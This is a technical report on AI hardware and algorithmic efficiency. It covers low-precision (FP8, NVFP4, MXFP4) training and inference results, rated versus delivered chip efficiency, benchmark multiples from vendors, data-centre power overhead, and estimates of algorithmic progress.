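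| Original | Stored in MXFP4 | Recovered | Stored in NVFP4 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.375 |
| −2.2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.844 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 |

The average error is 0.22 in MXFP4 and 0.05 in NVFP4. This block is close to the worst case for MXFP4, which leaves the values 4 and 6 unused here. If the largest number had been exactly 6, both formats would have used a scale of 1 and given identical results.

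To multiply this block by another, say one with stored values 1, −2, 1 and 6 and a scale of 0.25, the chip multiplies the stored values in pairs and adds the products. In NVFP4 that gives 6 + 8 + 1.5 + 3 = 18.5. The chip then multiplies this sum by both scales, which gives 18.5 × 0.5625 × 0.25 = 2.60. The exact answer is 2.575, so the error is 1%. In MXFP4 the answer is 2.75, an error of 7%.

The chip adds each block's result to a running total in FP32, because a short format would lose small contributions. In BF16, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 0.9 to 256 leaves it unchanged. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its largest 4-bit training run, describes a failure of this kind. The engineers had switched from FP32 to BF16 for summing the gradients of the last layer, to speed up communication between chips. After about 8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), the model's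 error began to rise. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, restored FP32 and resumed training normally.

Gradients also need a different kind of rounding. Ordinary rounding turns 2.2 into 2 every time, and this bias can build up over many training steps. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 3 with 20% probability and into 2 otherwise, so the average is correct, but it makes individual errors larger. In Nvidia's tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training became stable when researchers used stochastic rounding on gradients and failed when they used it on weights (the stored parameters) or activations (the intermediate results).

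Finally, developers leave some parts of the model in longer formats, which limits the speedup. For its 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, in BF16. It also kept the attention calculations in BF16 or FP32 and a master copy of every weight in FP32. If 15% of the arithmetic runs at BF16 speed and the rest runs four times as fast, the total time is 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 0.36 of the BF16 time. That is 2.8× as fast as running everything in BF16, but only 1.4× as fast as running everything in FP8. On a GB300, it would be 1.7× as fast as FP8.

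### Training experiments

Researchers usually test a format by training the same model twice and comparing the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known case for 8 bits in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model trained mostly in FP8 on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek did not train a full-size copy in BF16, but on two smaller models the loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16.

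Nvidia's 2025 study did the same for 4 bits, with FP8 as the baseline. The gap was below 1% for most of the run and slightly above 1.5% by the end. Test scores barely changed except in programming. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On programming tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a difference Nvidia suspects is noise.

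*Nemotron 3 Ultra* extends the evidence to a model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. The engineers took three checkpoints from the 4-bit run and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. Switching to BF16 reduced the loss by less than 0.4% on average. Using BF16 from the start could have reduced it more, because a model that switches late might not recover everything it lost earlier. Training also became unstable a second time, at around 16 trillion tokens, for reasons the engineers could not determine. Switching to BF16 did not fix the instability, so 4-bit arithmetic probably did not cause it.

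In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several earlier recipes. Their recipe cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on another, much more than results varied between repeated runs. It still required higher precision in the last 15% of layers. When they quantised every layer, training of the smaller model broke down after 300 billion tokens.

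| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 test runs | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | below 0.25% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | about 1.5% at the end |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
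| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 branches | below 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | below 0.81% |

Closing even these small gaps takes a lot of computation. In Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter comparison, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, which had a loss about one percentage point lower. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap would take about 60% more tokens, and closing a 0.4% gap about 13% more. After accounting for the extra tokens, 4-bit training with the smaller gap would be 1.2× as fast as FP8 on a GB200 and 1.5× as fast on a GB300. With the larger gap, it would be slightly slower than FP8 on a GB200 and barely faster on a GB300.

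This calculation is rough and probably too pessimistic. The exchange rate comes from a small model that had already been trained on a lot of data, so extra tokens helped it less than extra parameters might have. Developers can also close much of the gap. When Nvidia switched its 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap disappeared. Switching only the forward pass (where the model makes its predictions) left a gap of 0.5%, with just 6% of the total computation done in BF16. Still, the practical gain from 4-bit training is well below the two- to threefold increase over FP8 on the specification sheet.

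### The best precision for a fixed amount of computation

Shorter numbers make each operation cheaper, so a developer can afford a larger model. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to find the point where this stops being worthwhile. They trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and found that lowering precision has much the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters and P bits per number performs like a full-precision model with

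N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures sensitivity to rounding. The cube arises because they shortened three sets of numbers: weights, activations and the values that the attention mechanism stores. They assumed that training cost is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits.

They concluded that 7 to 8 bits is best, whatever the computing budget, and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. Setting γ to 4 roughly reproduces both results:

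| Bits | Share of parameters that count | Parameters at equal cost | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 8 | 0.49 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 is a clear gain. Going down to 4 bits loses most of that gain, and going down to 2 leaves the developer much worse off.

Recent 4-bit methods do better than this table suggests, partly because Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to integer formats. Integers are evenly spaced, so small values can round to zero, whereas the rounding error of a floating-point number shrinks with the number. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows mathematically, for a much simpler kind of model, that both types of error reduce the effective amount of data, but only the integer type also reduces the effective number of parameters. *Quartet*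 (2025) fitted a similar law to 4-bit floating-point training and found that 4 bits might have been the best choice for models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that these laws miss an error that no amount of data or parameters removes. In its example, a single weight has an ideal value of 0.25 but must be rounded to a whole number. The best available value is 0, but training keeps pushing the unrounded weight back and forth across the rounding boundary at 0.5, so the rounded weight is 1 in a quarter of the training steps. Making each update smaller does not stop this cycle.

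Such an error hardly matters in a poor model, but it makes up more of the loss as the model improves. The best precision therefore rises with the computing budget. If 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast, their law implies that 8 bits is best for the forward pass above about 10²⁰ operations, and for all of training above about 5 × 10²². Training a frontier model takes around 10²⁶ operations.

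If the law holds at that scale, leading developers should stay at 8 bits. The law fitted the data better than *Quartet*'s did, but the largest of the 375 training runs behind it used only about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Kim and colleagues also trained on at most 36 billion tokens, and short runs can be misleading. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

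The result in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also fits the law poorly. Nvidia used roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100 times the level above which, under the law, training should use 8 bits throughout, and measured a smaller gap than in its smaller models. The law also assumes that precision stays fixed for the whole run, so it does not cover runs that switch to a longer format near the end.

### Running finished models

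Short number formats harm inference less than training, because inference needs no gradients and its rounding errors do not accumulate in the weights. The simplest method is to train a model in 16 bits and quantise it afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more damage when the model has been trained on more data per parameter, and that beyond some point, extra training data makes the quantised model worse. They attribute this to heavily trained models storing more information in each weight. Developers can limit the damage by continuing training for a while with rounding applied.

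*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia used a version of this method for a 120-billion-parameter model. Across 36 benchmarks, the NVFP4 version kept a median of 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy and produced 2.43 times as much output per second. The median could hide larger losses on a few tasks, and the speedup is well short of the rated fourfold, but the results are strong evidence that 4-bit inference works.

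Most models that their developers call 4-bit are only partly 4-bit. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release all use 4-bit storage mainly for their expert weights. These are large groups of parameters that take up most of the memory, and the model uses only a few of the groups for each token. Attention and other sensitive parts stay at 8 or 16 bits.

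A model can store its weights in 4 bits but calculate at higher precision. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026). Nvidia's Rubin can use its fastest 4-bit circuits only if weights and activations are both 4-bit. The shorter weights still save energy because the chip reads less from memory, but FP4 ratings overstate how much arithmetic the chip can do per joule when running such a model.

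Measured speedups can also be misleading when the software changes along with the number format. Palaniappan (2026), in *DEEP-GAP*, ran an image-recognition model on Nvidia's L4 GPU. Moving from 32 to 16 bits made it 1.8 times as fast, and moving from 16 to 8 bits made it another 6.9 times as fast. The shorter format cannot explain all of the second speedup, because the 8-bit tests also used much better optimised software.

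### How many halvings are left

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes number formats, and they calculate that it shows nearly twice as much progress as they find. But if a model answers equally well in 4 bits, the saving is real to its users. The experiments support this argument almost fully for 8-bit training and largely for 4-bit inference, but for 4-bit training they support only a fraction of the rated gain. The objection to mixing formats is still sound for forecasts.

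Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. If each doubled efficiency, the total gain would be fourfold, equal to about four years of growth at 40% a year. The real gain would be smaller, partly because scale factors take up more of the total as numbers shrink. With NVFP4's block size, 1-bit numbers would need 1.5 bits each including scale factors, a third of the current 4.5. Multiplication also offers little further saving, since an FP4 multiplier already handles only two bits from each number, and the chip would still have to add up the results in a longer format.

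Model quality is a bigger obstacle. *QuEST* (2025) presents a method for training models stably with 1-bit weights and activations, but 4 bits gave the best results for a given amount of memory once the models had enough training data. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a curve in which each additional bit per weight helps less than the one before, so each successive halving of the number of bits reduces quality more than the last. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* estimates that 4 to 8 bits give the best trade-off between cost and performance.

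If developers could train every layer in 4 bits, the speedup over BF16 on a GB200 would rise from 2.8× to 4×, a further gain of about 1.4×. So far, training of larger models has broken down when no layers were kept in higher precision.

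## What measured throughput shows: the gap between rated and delivered efficiency

A chip reaches its rated efficiency only if its arithmetic units never wait. In real use they wait for data from memory, results from other chips, and enough user requests to process together. Delivered efficiency can therefore grow more slowly than rated efficiency, or much faster when a new system removes a delay that held back the old one.

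### When memory sets the speed

A language model writes its answers one token at a time. To produce each token, the chip reads every parameter it needs from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far. It then does only about one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

Engineers estimate the speed with a roofline model, which compares the time a chip needs for reading with the time it needs for arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two:

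time per step = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s)

Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. In FP8 it does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose it runs a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, and each user's cache takes up 1 gigabyte. With one user, the chip reads 71 gigabytes per token, which takes 8.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with ten times the FLOP/s but the same memory bandwidth would produce tokens no faster.

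Batching, or serving several users at once, helps because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. It still reads each user's cache separately. The last column assumes the chip always draws 1,000 watts.

| Users | Data read per step | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 0.03 ms | 113 | 113 | 8.9 J |
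| 10 | 80 GB | 10 ms | 0.3 ms | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 J |
| 90 | 160 GB | 20 ms | 2.8 ms | 50 | 4,500 | 0.22 J |
| 110 | 180 GB | 22.5 ms | 3.4 ms | 44 | 4,889 | 0.20 J |

At 110 users the memory is full, but the chip uses only 15% of its peak FLOP/s. Energy per token differs by a factor of 43 between the first and last rows, on the same chip with the same model. The real difference would be smaller, because a chip that is waiting draws less than full power.

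The imbalance between computing speed and memory bandwidth has grown. From the A100 to Rubin, low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 11-fold. At small batch sizes, generating text takes one or two operations per byte read, while chip designers plan for two to three hundred, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. A few companies avoid the problem by building memory into the chip. Groq's chip can move 150,000 gigabytes a second this way, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, about 19 times the B200's bandwidth.

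A chip processes all of a prompt's tokens together, so it reads the parameters once for thousands of tokens. In the example above, a 10,000-token prompt needs 0.3 seconds of arithmetic and only 0.009 seconds to read the parameters. Training also uses very large batches, so rated FLOP per watt is a much better guide to training than to text generation.

Training also loses time to failures and recovery. Google calls the share of time in which a training system makes progress its goodput. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 chips. They report 97% by a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

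One way to use the idle arithmetic is multi-token prediction, in which small additions to the model predict the next few tokens and the full model checks all the predictions in one pass. If several are right, the model produces several tokens for one reading of its parameters. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that this cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one setup, with no significant loss of accuracy. The technique helps less with large batches, which leave less arithmetic idle.

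### Links between chips, cache space and software

The largest models need many chips, and the links between chips affect how much each chip has to read. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion parameters. If 32 GPUs share one copy, each holds and reads about 21 billion. If an operator splits the same GPUs into four independent groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, so each GPU has to read four times as many parameters.

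Sharing one copy of a model across many GPUs requires fast links between them. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction, while the usual network between servers carries 50 to 100. Nvidia's standard servers connect eight GPUs by NVLink, and its NVL72 racks connect 72. Patel and colleagues compared the server and the rack using the same generation of GPU. When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in the server. At 130 tokens a second, the batches were so small that eight GPUs were enough, and the rack had almost no advantage. Rated FLOP per watt would not predict either result.

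Memory size also matters, especially for coding agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every turn. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded real coding sessions and replayed them on different systems. In their tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of all requests had more than 88,000 input tokens, while the median output was 413 tokens. A server can skip most of the work on the input if its cache still holds the earlier results.

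A B300 has 50% more memory than a B200, but a server with eight B300s could cache almost twice as many tokens as one with eight B200s (43 million compared with 22 million). The model's parameters take up the same space on both servers, so all the extra memory goes to the cache. The B300 server ran 384 sessions at once and had 91% of the input cached in GPU memory. The B200 server ran 196 sessions with 73% cached there, and it had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

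If the cached results are missing, the server computes them again. In one poorly configured test of another model, the server reused cached results for 28.8% of its input when it could have reused them for 96%. It processed the other 71% instead of 4%, about 18 times as much. The chips were busy throughout, so a high utilisation figure can include a lot of work that better software would avoid.

Software can change measured efficiency quickly. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's throughput had doubled at some response speeds in about four months, on the same hardware. The older H200 did not improve, because its software was already close to the limit. This makes tests of new chips hard to interpret. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the previous Blackwell GPUs and the same 8-bit speed. In the February 2026 tests, they were up to 1.5 times as fast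 at 8 bits but only 1.1 times as fast at 4 bits, possibly because engineers had not finished optimising the software.

### Google's Ironwood: rated and measured gains

Google has published both rated and measured figures for three generations of its chips. From the TPU v5p to Ironwood, the measured efficiency gain was about 3.7×, between the rated gains of 2.8× at BF16 and 5.6× counting FP8. The measured gain is based on the carbon dioxide emitted from running the chips (operational emissions) per operation that Google's workloads actually used.

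Jouppi and colleagues define this operational figure as the emissions per unit of electricity divided by the measured performance per watt. If the electricity is equally clean for both chips, a 3.7-fold fall in emissions means a 3.7-fold rise in delivered efficiency. Google appears to have assumed this, since the ratio between the chips stays the same whether or not it counts its clean energy purchases.

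The rated figures give three possible efficiency gains, depending on what limits the workload. Ironwood's TDP is about 1.8 times the v5p's, and its memory bandwidth is 2.6 times as high.

| What limits the workload | Gain per chip | Gain per watt of TDP |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| BF16 arithmetic | 5.0× | 2.8× |
| FP8 arithmetic | 10.1× | 5.6× |

One would expect a gain of 3.7× if about half of all operations had moved to FP8 and utilisation had stayed the same. Other mixtures would also fit, since utilisation may have changed and the chips may draw different shares of their TDP. But if Google's workloads had spent most of their time waiting for memory, the gain would probably have been well below 2.8×.

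The improvement is slower over a longer period. Without credit for clean energy, operational emissions per 10¹⁸ operations were 793 grams for the TPU v4 of 2021, 712 for the v5p and 195 for Ironwood. That is a 4.1-fold improvement in four years, or 1.42× a year, almost the same as the long-run trend in rated 16-bit efficiency. This is probably the best public evidence on how fast delivered efficiency grows, because Google measured production machines, but it covers only three chips from one company, and nearly all of the gain came with Ironwood.

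The same figures allow a rough estimate of the absolute gap. If the electricity caused 370 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average, 195 grams corresponds to about half a trillion useful operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, a chip of similar age, is rated at 2.3 trillion per joule at 16 bits.

### Tokens and agents per megawatt

Independent benchmarks avoid FLOP altogether and count what users receive. They differ in the work they test and in which equipment's power they include.

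The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Power, which measures the electricity that a complete system uses on standard AI tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which reports tokens per second per megawatt, counting all the power that an operator has to set aside for the system, including its share of the facility. The older InferenceX tests use single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The newer version, AgentX, uses recorded coding sessions.

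Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures agents per megawatt. It replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds simulated agents until the system can no longer meet a response-speed target. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent, with limits on the wait for the first token. The measured power covers only the GPUs and their memory, not other processors, networking or cooling.

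At the slowest target, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack ran 91,507 agents per megawatt, according to Forkast, about 20 times as many as the H200. The GB300 therefore used 11 watts of GPU power per agent. AMD's MI355X ran 3,551 per megawatt, so the GB300 was 26 times as efficient.

InferenceX gives a different ratio for the same two chips. On the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis lists 8.1 million tokens per second per megawatt for the GB300 and 4.6 million for the MI355X, a ratio of 1.8. At a lower-throughput setting, the figures are 2.6 million and 2.1 million, a ratio of 1.3.

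Configuration probably explains a large part of the 26-fold gap between the GB300 and the MI355X, though the models, dates and power boundaries also differ. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 for AgentPerf, while Artificial Analysis set up the MI355X itself and warned that AMD's results had more room to improve. By specification, the MI355X is only about 12% less efficient than the B300 at 16 bits. The measured gap is therefore a poor guide to how much AMD's hardware could do per joule with better software.

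### How the choice of speed produces very large multiples

NVIDIA reports three figures for how much more the GB300 rack delivers per megawatt than an H200 server:

- up to 40× on DeepSeek R1 with requests of fixed length
- up to 15× on DeepSeek V4 Pro with agent sessions
- up to 80× on Kimi K3 with agent sessions.

The rated gain is only three- to fourfold, even counting a 4-bit operation on the new chip as equal to an 8-bit operation on the old one. The rest of the difference comes from how badly the H200 performs at the chosen settings. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and eight H200s have only 1.1 terabytes of memory. The old system therefore has to spread the model over several servers with slow links between them. Quilici and colleagues add that nobody has put much effort into optimising Kimi K3 for that generation.

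Response speed has an even larger effect. We can compare the B200 from the roofline example with a hypothetical chip that has the same arithmetic speed and power, twice the memory bandwidth, and enough memory for all its users. Each chip serves as many users as it can at a given response speed.

| Speed per user | Users on the old chip | Users on the new chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 90 | 250 | 2.8× |
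| 100 tokens/s | 10 | 90 | 9× |
| 113 tokens/s | 1 | 72 | 72× |

At 113 tokens a second, the old chip spends almost all its time reading parameters for a single user. The new chip reads the same parameters in half the time, which leaves the other half for users' caches. An engineer could truthfully report a gain of 2.8× or 72× for the same change in hardware. At slightly higher speeds, the old chip cannot serve any users, so the gain becomes infinite.

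Published results follow this pattern. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell systems delivered 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 generation at 40 tokens a second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second.

Nvidia's best-known claim for its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, also applies at a high speed, 160 tokens a second per user. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, announced up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 rack at that speed, on agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia measured this itself, and SemiAnalysis had not reviewed the result when Nvidia published it in August 2026. Rubin's rated efficiency at 8 bits is about twice the B300's.

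SemiAnalysis got a much smaller number from another set of Nvidia's claims. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts Vera Rubin at 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200 rack, which is older than the GB300. If both numbers measured the same improvement, the gain over the older system should be the larger one.

OpenAI's results for Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom, depend on the setting in the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*, OpenAI reported 1.5 to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB200 and GB300 on three open models. At the fastest settings the GB300 could reach, the reported advantage was 8.6 to 104 times.

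OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in OpenAI's tests, so its advantage per watt actually drawn could be larger. OpenAI also gave power figures that include each chip's share of the facility, which are 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 2.55 for the GB300. Tom's Hardware reports that the advantage narrows on this basis, though these two figures alone would widen it slightly. The advantage shrinks to at most about 1.5× if the GB300 uses multi-token prediction, which Jalapeño did not use.

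Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but have not seen results for agent sessions, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Rubin the fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory and Nvidia was already starting to ship it. If the 5.4-fold figure holds under similar conditions, Rubin would be well ahead.

None of these multiples can be used as an annual growth rate. Nvidia picked its 15× for the GB300 and its 30× for Vera Rubin from different points on a curve, so they can't be multiplied to give a 450-fold gain over the H200. Much of the gain at high speeds also came from linking 72 GPUs instead of eight. Nvidia could link more in future, but the benefit shrinks once a model and its users' caches fit comfortably within one group.

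### Growth in total inference capacity

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gain across the chips that companies buy. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (November 2026), Li introduced an index of inference performance designed to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Later that month, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6×.

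Dividing one figure by the other gives about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit speed as a year earlier. Faster memory probably accounts for a good part of this increase. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1× a year.

The 4.6× includes the effect of buying more chips, so it is not an efficiency gain. If rated 8-bit efficiency grew by 1.3× to 1.4×, as it has for Nvidia's recent chips, agent work per watt would have grown by roughly 2.3× to 2.5×. This is far below the vendors' multiples but well above the trend in rated efficiency. The estimate covers a single year in which many buyers were moving to large racks, so the next year's gain could easily be smaller.

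### What remains to gain from cooling and power delivery

The overhead estimate of about 2.4 from Epoch AI is for Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation. It is the product of three factors:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44

- The first factor is the power of a complete server divided by the power of its GPUs. It covers other processors and the links inside the rack, and comes from Nvidia's specifications.
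- The second factor adds switches between servers and management computers, according to one of Nvidia's reference designs.
- The third factor is peak PUE, which adds cooling, lighting and losses in power delivery. Epoch AI averaged two estimates, 1.44 and 1.35.

In a 100-megawatt facility, the GPUs get about 41 megawatts, the rest of the servers 22, switches and management 9, and cooling and electrical losses 29. These figures add up to 101 because of rounding.

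Perfect cooling and power delivery would cut PUE from 1.4 to 1, so a site could run at most 1.4 times as many chips on the same power. A more realistic target of 1.1 would allow 1.27 times as many. At the long-run rate, chips become 1.4 times as efficient in about a year. The PUE of 1.4 is for peak operation because operators have to plan for the hottest days. Average PUE over a year is usually lower, so the possible savings on the electricity bill are smaller.

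The other two factors are harder to reduce without hurting efficiency. Part of the overhead power runs the links that let 72 GPUs share one copy of a model, and those links nearly tripled throughput per GPU in one test by Patel and colleagues. A design with less overhead could easily deliver fewer tokens per megawatt.

Epoch AI's estimate relies on reference designs, and real sites vary. OpenAI's comparison implies a lower overhead for the GB300, about 1.8 (2.55 ÷ 1.4), perhaps because it doesn't assume that every component peaks at once. If so, part of the apparent overhead is a safety margin in planning, and better power management can recover some of it.

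### Fitting more chips under a fixed power limit

Operators have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to run at its maximum all the time. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that under this static method, a busy rack cannot use the power that a lightly loaded rack next to it leaves unused. Under dynamic management, software monitors the whole site and moves the power allowance to wherever the load is.

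Suppose each rack can draw up to 100 kilowatts but averages 70. With static reservations, a 1-megawatt room holds 10 racks and draws 700 kilowatts on average. With dynamic management, it could hold 14 racks and average 980 kilowatts. Whenever the racks' combined demand would exceed 1 megawatt, the software has to slow some of them down. This reduces their speed by a smaller percentage than their power, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage.

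Nvidia sells such a system, called DSX MaxLPS. Koparkar writes that it fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Nvidia's design for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts relies on it. If that design already includes the 40%, the static method would have allowed about 28,600 GPUs at 3.5 kilowatts each. That power per GPU seems plausible, since Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin server draws 3 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. Tom's Hardware considers Nvidia's computing speeds for the site to be estimates and expects real workloads to achieve much less.

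The gain depends on racks being busy at different times. Inference for many customers probably suits the method well. In a large training run, thousands of chips do the same thing at the same time, so their power use tends to peak together, which leaves less power to share.

Dynamic management lets a site do more work with a fixed grid connection, but by itself it hardly reduces the energy needed for each operation. In the example, the room does 40% more work and uses 40% more electricity. Once average draw reaches the limit, dynamic management can't provide any further gain. A 40% gain from power management and a cut in PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 would together allow about 1.8 times as many chips. Chip efficiency improving at 40% a year would provide the same gain in less than two years.

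## What studies of algorithms show: more capability from each operation

Better algorithms get more capability from the operations that chips and data centres perform with each joule. Most studies find that algorithms have improved faster than chips, but the estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, partly because the studies measure different things. The lowest estimate comes from an experiment that held computation fixed, as a power limit would.

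### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train newer models to the same accuracy as an old one and compare how much computation each needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012. By 2019, training a model to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation, an improvement of 1.7× a year.

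For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's prediction error, size, amount of training data and publication date. They then fitted variants of this formula:

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. E is the error that no model can remove. The next term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last is the error from having too little data. The two exponentials represent algorithmic progress by making these two errors shrink each year even if N and D stay the same.

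According to the formula, a model trained a year later can reach the same error with N smaller by a factor of e^(a/α) and D smaller by a factor of e^(b/β). Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the computation needed falls by the product of the two factors.

If α = β = 0.1, a = 0.04 and b = 0.06, the two errors shrink by about 4% and 6% a year.

- N can fall by a factor of e^0.4 = 1.49.
- D can fall by a factor of e^0.6 = 1.82.
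- Computation can fall by a factor of 1.49 × 1.82 = 2.7.

A result that took 10²⁴ operations would then take 3.7 × 10²³ a year later, and the requirement would halve every 8.3 months.

These illustrative values are close to the real result. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the conference version, they gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 a year.

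The interval is wide partly because the method divides small yearly improvements by small exponents. If α and β were 0.08 in the example, the same improvements would imply 3.5× a year instead of 2.7×. Developers also enlarged their models while they improved their algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data. The formula doesn't separate better algorithms from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" in these studies includes both.

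### Why the estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year

Later studies mostly use test scores rather than prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale. Its main estimate is 6× a year, with confidence intervals spanning 2× to 50× across model families.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. For each level of capability, it finds the model that reached that level with the least training computation so far, and measures how quickly that minimum falls. The weighted average over capability levels is 60× a year, and the median is 16×. A reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods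 with extra computation. When a competitor matches such a model with less computation, part of the apparent progress is a return to what other developers could already do.

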